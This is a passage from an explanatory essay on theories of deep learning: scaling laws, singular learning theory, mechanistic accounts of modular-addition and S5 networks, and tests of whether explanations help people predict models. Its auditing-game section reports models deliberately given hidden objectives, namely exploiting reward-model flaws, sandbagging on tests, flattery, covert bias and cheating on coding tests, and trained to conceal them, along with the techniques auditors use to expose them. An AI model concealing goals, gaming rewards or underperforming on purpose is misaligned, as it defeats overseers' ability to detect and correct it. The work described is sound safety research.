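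Someone who used μP in 2022 could predict what would happen at a different width, as the fifth level requires, but was apparently wrong about why. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred poorly in longer training runs with the more common version of weight decay. Someone who trusted the original argument would not have expected this. Correct predictions about one kind of change are therefore weak evidence that a theory is right, and a better test also changes the things that the theory treats as unimportant.

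### Predicting how fast the loss falls

Scaling laws are the most widely used regularities in the field. If P is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, a language model's loss is often close to

L(P) = L∞ + A/P^α,

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of data can lower. Developers usually find α by training several models and fitting a curve. They can then extrapolate to a larger model, but the curve doesn't tell them why α has the value it does, or what it would be for different data. Used this way, a scaling law belongs to the first level, since it extends a record of past behaviour.

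Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) note in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that fitting a curve without a floor can make α look less than half its true size. Suppose the loss is 1 + 1/√P, where P is the amount of data in some unit, so that the floor is 1 and α is 0.5. As P grows from 1 to 100, the loss falls from 2 to 1.1, and a curve without a floor would put α at 0.13. They also found that a small neural network fitted their measurements better than the standard formula for the combined effect of model size and data, though this better fit does not explain the scaling law.

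Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, tried to predict α from properties of the text. Their argument has three steps:

1. Words far apart in a text are less strongly related than words close together. The strength of the relationship at a distance of n tokens is proportional to 1/n^β.
2. A model can learn a relationship only if it stands out from the random noise in the training data, which is proportional to 1/√P. The longest distance a model can use is therefore proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
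3. Using more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty above the floor is proportional to 1/n^γ. Substituting the distance from the second step gives α = γ/(2β).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by language models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

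If these values are right, ten times as much data should reduce the part of the loss above the floor by about 35% for TinyStories and 28% for WikiText. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on different amounts of each text and estimated α from the results. Their estimates overlapped the predicted ranges when they used up to 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve and all 8 on the WikiText curve.

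This is a much harder test than fitting a curve, because they did not adjust γ or β to match the measured α. But the prediction is not entirely independent of training, because nobody can count every possible context in a large text, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. Their models also used only a few tens of tokens of context effectively, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. It is unclear whether the explanation holds at that scale.

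Barkeshli and colleagues found scaling laws where this explanation can't apply. They trained small language models to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by random links. The data contained no power laws, yet the loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of about 0.75. The next step of such a walk depends only on the current point, so a model gains nothing from a longer context. It can improve only by making better use of the context it already has. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that, for language, the error from using context imperfectly becomes negligible. Both results can be right, but only if scaling laws have more than one cause, in which case observing a power law isn't enough to identify its cause.

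### Objections to the programme

A theory of averages may not explain what a particular model computes. For D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image networks, such a theory might predict the average accuracy on pixelated images but not which network would do worst. It would be even less help in finding a backdoor in one model. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and personality to psychology. They think learning mechanics could help mechanistic interpretability by explaining when features should be directions in activation space, or why circuits form. In a few small cases, such as networks that learn modular addition, theorists have tried to explain both a mechanism and the delay before it appears.

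This division of labour is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting the objection. Physics didn't make biology unnecessary, and someone who wants to know whether one model is safe will still have to examine that model.

Critics also say that theory has had little contact with the most advanced models. Simon and colleagues admit that it plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, and that a theory of whole language models will take a long time. They reply that theories of small pieces can be useful sooner, and μP is their best example. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that used variants of it, and point to signs of similar methods in Llama 4, Grok-2 and GPT-4. Those models are no longer new, and engineers could have found a rule like μP by trial and error. Still, theorists derived μP from an idealised limit, and developers then used it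 on models that were very expensive to train.

Some complain that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues answer that large trained networks are recent and that other sciences took as long. They add that physicists found many laws, such as Boyle's law for gases, before anyone could explain them. This is a fair defence of collecting scaling laws, but not of treating them as explanations. Simon and colleagues list predicting the exponents in these laws in advance as an open problem, and say that no theory can yet do it reliably across realistic settings.

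The work on language statistics suggests that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of learning, although others think it needs only the first. The exponents come from the text, but only for models that quickly learn to use the available context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks trained on the same text to do worse.

### Singular learning theory

Some interpretability researchers start instead from singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. It concerns Bayesian learning, which gives every possible set of weights a probability based on how well it fits the data, rather than picking one set. A solution gains probability if many nearby weights work almost as well. For example, a loss of w² stays below 0.0001 only when w is within 0.01 of zero, while a loss of w⁴ stays below 0.0001 when w is within 0.1 of zero, a range ten times as wide.

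The theory measures this with a number λ, which is smaller for solutions with more room around them. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose a rough solution has L = 0.52 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one has L = 0.50 and λ = 20. With 1,000 examples, the rough solution wins, by about 589 to 638. With 10,000, the accurate one wins, by about 5,184 to 5,292. The learner therefore switches abruptly from one kind of solution to another as data accumulates, in what researchers call a phase transition.

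Like the theory of deep linear networks, singular learning theory predicts learning in stages, but it attributes them to a trade-off between accuracy and the room around each solution rather than to the speed at which training strengthens each pattern. Researchers who apply the theory to neural networks, an approach called developmental interpretability, try to understand training as a series of such transitions. Simon and colleagues see these researchers as pursuing the same goal with different tools. The main difficulty is that developers don't train networks by Bayesian learning. Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss from one starting point, and may stop long before reaching the solution that a Bayesian learner would favour. To explain a real network's stages this way, researchers need evidence that the room around a solution affects where ordinary training goes, and not only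 that λ changes when the network's behaviour does.

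## A test of the levels on one network: modular addition

Researchers have studied one kind of small network at all five levels, and rival teams have disputed several of the findings. The network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p, called the modulus. With p = 113, the inputs 70 and 80 should give 37, because 70 + 80 = 150 and 150 − 113 = 37. A clock does the same with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

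Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task, with 4 attention heads and 512 neurons in its MLP layer. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, so trying them all shows exactly what the finished network does. During training, the network saw 30% of the pairs and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

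### Numbers on a circle

The network first converts each number into a list of 128 values, its embedding. Nanda and colleagues split the embeddings into waves with a Fourier transform and found that only six frequencies were more than negligible. The rest of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A frequency k places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. With k = 14, for example, 70 is at 242° and 80 at 328°. Most of the neurons could also be labelled with a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity.

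At the third level, the network adds numbers by adding their angles, using three trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For 70 and 80 with k = 14, the first line is (−0.468)(0.849) − (−0.884)(−0.528) = −0.864, which is the cosine of 210°. Both 150 and 37 have this angle, because adding 113 to a number moves it round the circle a whole number of times. The last line scores each possible answer c, and 37 gets the highest possible score, 1.

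One frequency alone leaves close rivals. The answer 45 scores 0.998 with k = 14, because moving from 37 to 45 takes it 112/113 of the way round the circle. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five frequencies:

| Frequency | Score for 37 | Score for 45 | Score for 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
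| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

If the frequencies count equally, no wrong answer scores higher than 53. The real network gives them somewhat different weights, but a weighted sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variation in its output scores. Interventions also supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

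Nanda and colleagues knew the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but they did not explain how neurons that only add and apply ReLU could multiply sines and cosines.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock algorithm and found that similar networks often use a different one, which they called the Pizza algorithm. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. For example, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 8 and 8 all add up to 4 on a clock face. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of the third is at 8, directly opposite 2, so all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

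This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. The formula for the score has the same weakness:

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score.

To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong's team kept one circle of a network's embeddings at a time and compared the output with each formula. In a network whose attention always weighted both numbers equally, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. As the team increased the strength of attention, networks went from learning Pizza to learning Clock, and this change happened at a higher strength in wider networks.

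Both algorithms start from the same circles, so labelling every embedding correctly would not reveal how the network adds. Not all networks use circles, either. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had embeddings that passed Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circles. The team found lines and more complicated curves in some of the others but left them for later work.

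### The middle layer as an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the MLP layer of a Pizza network does its part. Its neurons fall into groups, one for each frequency. Each neuron in a group responds to a wave with its own shift φ, and its effect on the output follows a wave with a shift of 2φ. The shifts are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions therefore approximates an integral, in the way that adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

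∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and no neuron has to multiply anything.

Yip and colleagues then used the weights to prove a limit on the error of this approximation for all inputs, without running the network on them. The limit was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual errors, which they found by trying every input, were only 3% to 5%. The proof is loose because they could not efficiently account for the way errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out. It also covers only this step, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network. The account fitted some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched.

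This work also corrected the third-level account. The Pizza formula accounted for 86% of the variation in the whole network's output, but the Clock formula accounted for 98%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weak second frequency, twice the main one, in most neurons. This frequency adds a multiple of −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) to the score, which helps the right answer when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle and hurts it when they are close together. If this term were half as strong as the main one, the factor in front of the Clock's score would stay between 0.5 and 0.75 instead of ranging from 0 to 1, so the output would look much more like a Clock's.

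Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they hardly mattered to the final predictions, because the three main circles gave 99.7% accuracy without them. The two findings are compatible because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, and the extra circles mostly change how far its score is above the others.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem shows how remainders can identify a number: 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller moduli, but a network can do something similar. Each frequency arranges the numbers around the circle in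 a different order, and a neuron is active when the answer lies in a certain arc. Arcs from different frequencies have few numbers in common, so a handful of frequencies can identify the answer.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to score the right answer well above the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. Their description covers more networks than the earlier ones but leaves out some detail, such as whether a network is a Clock or a Pizza, which is still needed to predict what will happen if its attention is held fixed.

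### Rival accounts of networks that combine reorderings

Modular addition forms a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another group, S₅, contains the 120 ways of reordering five objects. A network trained on S₅ receives two reorderings and must identify the single reordering that has the same effect as applying one and then the other.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that these networks use a general form of the circle method. A matrix can represent a reordering much as a rotation can represent adding a number. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and compares the product with each possible answer. Two types of matrix accounted for 85% of the variation in one network's output. Removing the activity that represented the product for the more important type made the network perform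 worse than random guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that detect facts such as whether the combined reordering sends 1 to 5. The signals from the two inputs cancel if and only if it does. There are 25 such facts, and together they identify any reordering of five objects. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in a simple case where the matrices are single numbers. They also argued that much of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fitted their own account equally well.

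Their interventions seemed to confirm the new account. If it is right, the two signals should still cancel out when both have their signs reversed, and accuracy stayed at 100% in that test. Accuracy fell to 0% when only one sign was reversed, which should prevent the cancellation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested the accounts with compact proofs of accuracy. They trained 100 networks on S₅. Their proof based on Stander's account gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful bound from the matrix account either.

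They then found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices move a small set of points among themselves. In one case these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, which change places just as the five objects do. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, and the network adds the pairs' contributions. A proof based on this account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks.

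A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false, because researchers have to decide how to turn the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of Stander's account may have been too pessimistic. But when they inspected the networks on which their own proof failed, they found that many lacked some of the pairs or departed from the account in another way. Stander's interventions were less discriminating, since they gave results pointing in the same direction as before when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not be working as Stander's team had described.

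The new account keeps much of what both teams had observed about individual neurons, and mainly changes the explanation of how they work together. It also explains a previously unexplained finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learned one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common type needs five points, and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the rare type needs ten points and 100 neurons.

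### Why training finds circles

Other solutions also fit the data, so these findings don't explain why training produces circles. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation based on a network's margin. For one input, the margin is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, and the network's margin is the smallest of these over all inputs. Larger weights would increase the margin without changing any answers, so they compared networks whose weights have the same total size. Training with a very small penalty on the size of the weights favours the largest margin.

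They proved a theorem about networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. If the data include every pair of numbers, then in any network with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears. For p = 113, the theorem requires at least 448 neurons, and the network uses all 56 frequencies.

Nanda's transformer used only five frequencies. It does not contradict the theorem, because it does not meet the theorem's conditions, but this means the theorem leaves the best-known network largely unexplained. McCracken and colleagues found that the simplest ReLU networks do use all the frequencies, and that adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a few, though they do not know why.

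The theorem also establishes which solution is best, but not how training reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two-layer networks. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves grows much faster than the others and eventually dominates. In principle, researchers could therefore use a neuron's random starting weights to predict which frequency it will learn. The theory mostly covers neurons that square their input, but experiments with ReLU neurons showed the same patterns.

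*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data, again in a two-layer network. According to the paper, an earlier analysis assumed from the start that waves were relevant, but training need not find waves just because they can represent modular addition.

### Why generalisation comes late

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to look for hidden progress during training. One measure, restricted loss, kept only those frequencies in the output. Another, excluded loss, removed them and measured how well the network still did on its training examples. The two measures revealed three phases:

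- In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples without using the five frequencies.
- Up to about pass 9,400, it gradually built the circle mechanism, although its loss on unseen pairs stayed high.
- Between about 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised solution, and performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved.

Someone watching only the outputs would have missed thousands of passes of steady progress. But the researchers needed the final frequencies to calculate either measure, and they could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

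Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Varma and colleagues (2023) that predicts how a network will behave under different training conditions. The theory treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one under weight decay, which favours smaller weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas the circle mechanism needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. With few enough examples, memorising should need smaller weights than generalising, so a network that has already learned to generalise should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small dataset. Varma and colleagues confirmed this and called it ungrokking. They also predicted and found semi-grokking, in which a network generalises late and only partly.

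Grokking also depends on the training set-up. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and with enough training data they learned the training pairs and the unseen pairs at the same time. Barez and colleagues report that researchers can cause or prevent grokking by changing the size of the starting weights, and that it also happens on non-arithmetic tasks.

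### The order in which the knowledge arrived

Researchers reached the levels out of order. Nanda and colleagues described both the circles and how they combine in one paper in January 2023. That month, Andrey Gromov published a formula for the weights of a similar network with squaring neurons. This was a formal description, though Yip and colleagues say Gromov gave too little evidence that trained networks follow it. Morwani's theory of why circles appear came out in November 2023, a year before the formal account of the ReLU layer.

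In practice, the theory depended on the lower levels, because Morwani's team set out to explain features that others had already found. But their proof uses no measurements from a trained network, so someone could have written it before anyone looked inside one. The history is better evidence that researchers tend to work through the levels in order than that they logically have to.

Work at the fourth level also corrected mistakes at the third. Yip's team showed why a Pizza network's output resembles a Clock's, and failed proofs led Wu's team to networks that did not fit the team's own account. Researchers would probably have missed both findings if they had waited for a settled account of the interactions before attempting a formal description. Theories of training have corrected less so far. Morwani's theorem gave 56 frequencies, but Nanda's transformer had five. This mismatch exposed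 a limit of the theorem and did not change the list of five frequencies.

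## Measuring understanding by what people can do with it

Researchers know far more about how small networks do modular addition than about how any large language model works, but people can add numbers without that knowledge. Other researchers start from a practical task that should be harder without an understanding of the model, such as predicting its outputs or finding a hidden fault, and measure whether an explanation helps people do it. On this approach, people who do no better after reading an explanation have gained no understanding from it, even if they found it convincing.

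People given an explanation may do well because the task is easy or because they already know the subject, so a fair test also has to measure how well people do without the explanation.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations by who takes part and how realistic the task is:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses experts and real tasks. For example, loan officers could review the bank network's refusals with and without an explanation, and the bank could count how many wrong refusals they catch. A gain would be strong evidence that the explanation helps with that job, but experts' time is expensive and the result might not carry over to another job.
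- Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the network's output, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Researchers can recruit more people at a lower cost, but a task that anyone can do may leave out what makes the real one difficult.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. It scores explanations on a formal substitute for quality, such as the number of rules in a decision tree. This is cheap, but it means little unless earlier experiments with people have shown that the substitute is a good one.

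The analyst's false tree for the bank's network has only two rules, so it would do very well on a test that counts an explanation's parts. Counting parts also doesn't let us compare different types of explanation, such as one that uses five input features and one that uses five past cases.

Most scores for labels and circuits are functionally grounded, even when a language model is used in place of a human reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to connect the three kinds of evaluation by filling in a table of how well each explanation method performs on each real task. The table could then help predict the best method for a new task. They acknowledged that this would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

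### How much an explanation improves prediction

In a simulatability experiment, people predict a model's outputs on new inputs. The simulatability effect is

accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Suppose volunteers predict the decisions of the bank's network before and after seeing the analyst's tree. They do this for ordinary applications, where income and postcode almost always go together, and for applications in which someone has changed only the income:

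| Applications | Without the tree | With the tree | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 95% | +25 points |
| Only income changed | 60% | 40% | −20 points |

The same explanation helps people in one test and misleads them in the other, so a simulatability effect means little unless researchers report which inputs they used.

It is also harder to gain 25 points when people are already right 70% of the time than when they are right half the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the effect by the largest possible improvement:

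normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The tree's normalised gain is 0.25/0.30 ≈ 0.83 on ordinary applications and −0.20/0.40 = −0.5 on the others. A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative score means it made predictions less accurate.

### Early tests on people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments designed to isolate the effect of explanations on how well people predict a model's outputs. Some earlier studies asked people to predict outputs for the same inputs that the explanations covered, which can give away the answer. For example, LIME fits a simple linear model around one input, and its explanation includes the network's likely output.

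Hase and Bansal asked 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and its output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The researchers balanced the items so that students could not do well just by giving the true answer.

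The experiment compared five explanation methods and collected 2,166 responses. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. A method that compares each input with a similar stored example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points, from an average of 63%. The other 18 estimates ranged from −3 to +7 points, and none was statistically significant. Even the two successes are uncertain, because with 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if no explanation had any effect.

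One failure involved a review that called a film "bittersweet", which the network had judged positive. A method that produces rules gave that word as a sufficient condition for the output. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed other words too, so the rule no longer applied and gave no indication of what the network would do. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this item.

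Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's outputs better with explanations they rated highly. On the census data, a combination of four methods received an average rating of 5.1 but raised students' accuracy by only 0.3 points. This result, like the illusion of explanatory depth, is a reason not to measure understanding by asking people whether they understand.

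### Explanations that models give of themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in words, which the small classifiers in Hase and Bansal's study could not do. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. For each question, they found another case in the same dataset that differed in at most two ways. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer for that second case, with and without seeing its explanation for the first.

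Models' explanations of their own answers raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. They helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

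Those predictors were models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that self-explanations also improved people's predictions and increased their confidence. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. This kind of improvement is evidence of better knowledge at the first of the five levels, because a reader can learn which facts about a patient affect the answer without learning anything about the model's components.

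Using language models in place of people makes these tests much cheaper but adds a source of error. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the test items were ones the classifier got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. The predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, even without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. A predictor that matched all of the classifier's correct answers would also have to match 40% of its mistakes to reach 0.7. The predictors seem to have solved the task themselves and made some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

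Explanations then changed the scores only slightly, and their content sometimes made no difference. For example, one classifier chose a person's profession from a short biography. One method explained its "dentist" class with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another used words such as "professor" and "scholarship". Predictors had the same average score, 0.712, with either method's explanations.

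An earlier study had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation could then score well just by revealing the names. Their deliberately empty explanation, which said in effect that Class 0 meant "surgeon", beat every real method. Subtracting the accuracy achieved without an explanation does not solve this problem, because revealing the names does raise accuracy, even though it explains nothing about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation in every test that hides the names, and using more items on which the classifier is wrong.

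### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a fault into a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. General knowledge of the subject helps less here, because an ordinary model would not have the fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave a language model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers, then trained it further to conceal this. Three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the objective.

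Two of the techniques from that work require no access to the model's internals. One gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. The other gives it raw text to continue, without the conversation format. Either may reveal information that the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

Four teams and one model are too few to measure how much each tool contributes, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the game. The result may also depend on which fault the model has. In another 2025 game, Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough.

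Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by using a language model as the auditor. They built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted the behaviours by training some models on example conversations and others on invented documents describing the behaviour.

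The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target and tool.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Raw text to continue, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
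| Writing the user's messages, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model. Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly with targets that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those targets, the five internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On targets with the stronger training, the internal tools did about 4 points worse than conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders, one of the five, gave little benefit on any group of targets.

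This comparison overstates the case for questioning the model. Much of the success of the three outside techniques came from trying many varied prompts, since without the second model they did no better than conversation. Three of the internal tools only read activations from 50 general prompts, which might never have triggered the behaviour. Continuing raw text also worked best on models trained on documents that described them, and those models may have repeated the descriptions. An ordinary model's developers would not have written a description of its hidden faults for it to repeat.

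The auditor often failed to use good evidence. Some targets cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for that kind of cheating. In another case, autoencoders helped it find a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1. The success rates depend on both the tool and the auditor, so a better auditor might get more out of the same tools.

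### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planting a behaviour in a model gives researchers a known right answer only if the model learned the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered Qwen3-14B model. Seven models passed. If an auditor failed to find the planted behaviour in one of the other six, the auditor might not be at fault. These results may not apply to the larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original model did in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests.

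Even a successfully planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that brief training on a narrow topic changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activity, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Success in finding a behaviour also depended heavily on how they planted it and trained the model to hide it. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of targets and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with an unintended fault.

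In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on real users' prompts, picked out unexpected responses, and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B was wrong about the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two quantities that were not the maximum and minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

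They then tested whether tools for examining a model's activations helped another model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effects of such edits. Opus read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here. Results were similar with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings for the tools.

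The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But for edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included the causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor was given information about components but needed information about how they interacted, which is the difference between the second and third levels.

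The result could arise because internal tools work only on planted behaviours, or because finding a hidden behaviour is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues also let the predictor read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. This ruled out the interventions that provide most of the evidence at the third level.

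Training models on the results of these experiments was more successful. The models became better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, including in settings unlike those in the training data. This happened without any person learning anything new about how the models work.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Results like these have divided researchers over what to aim for. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. They also recommended trying simple methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals.

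Their best argument is that researchers easily fool themselves without such tests. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, comparing designs by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a few features. The team could not learn from better scores what the autoencoders were good for. They learned more by using autoencoder features to build classifiers, which generally did not cope better with unfamiliar inputs, contrary to what the team had expected. The team still thinks autoencoders are useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal.

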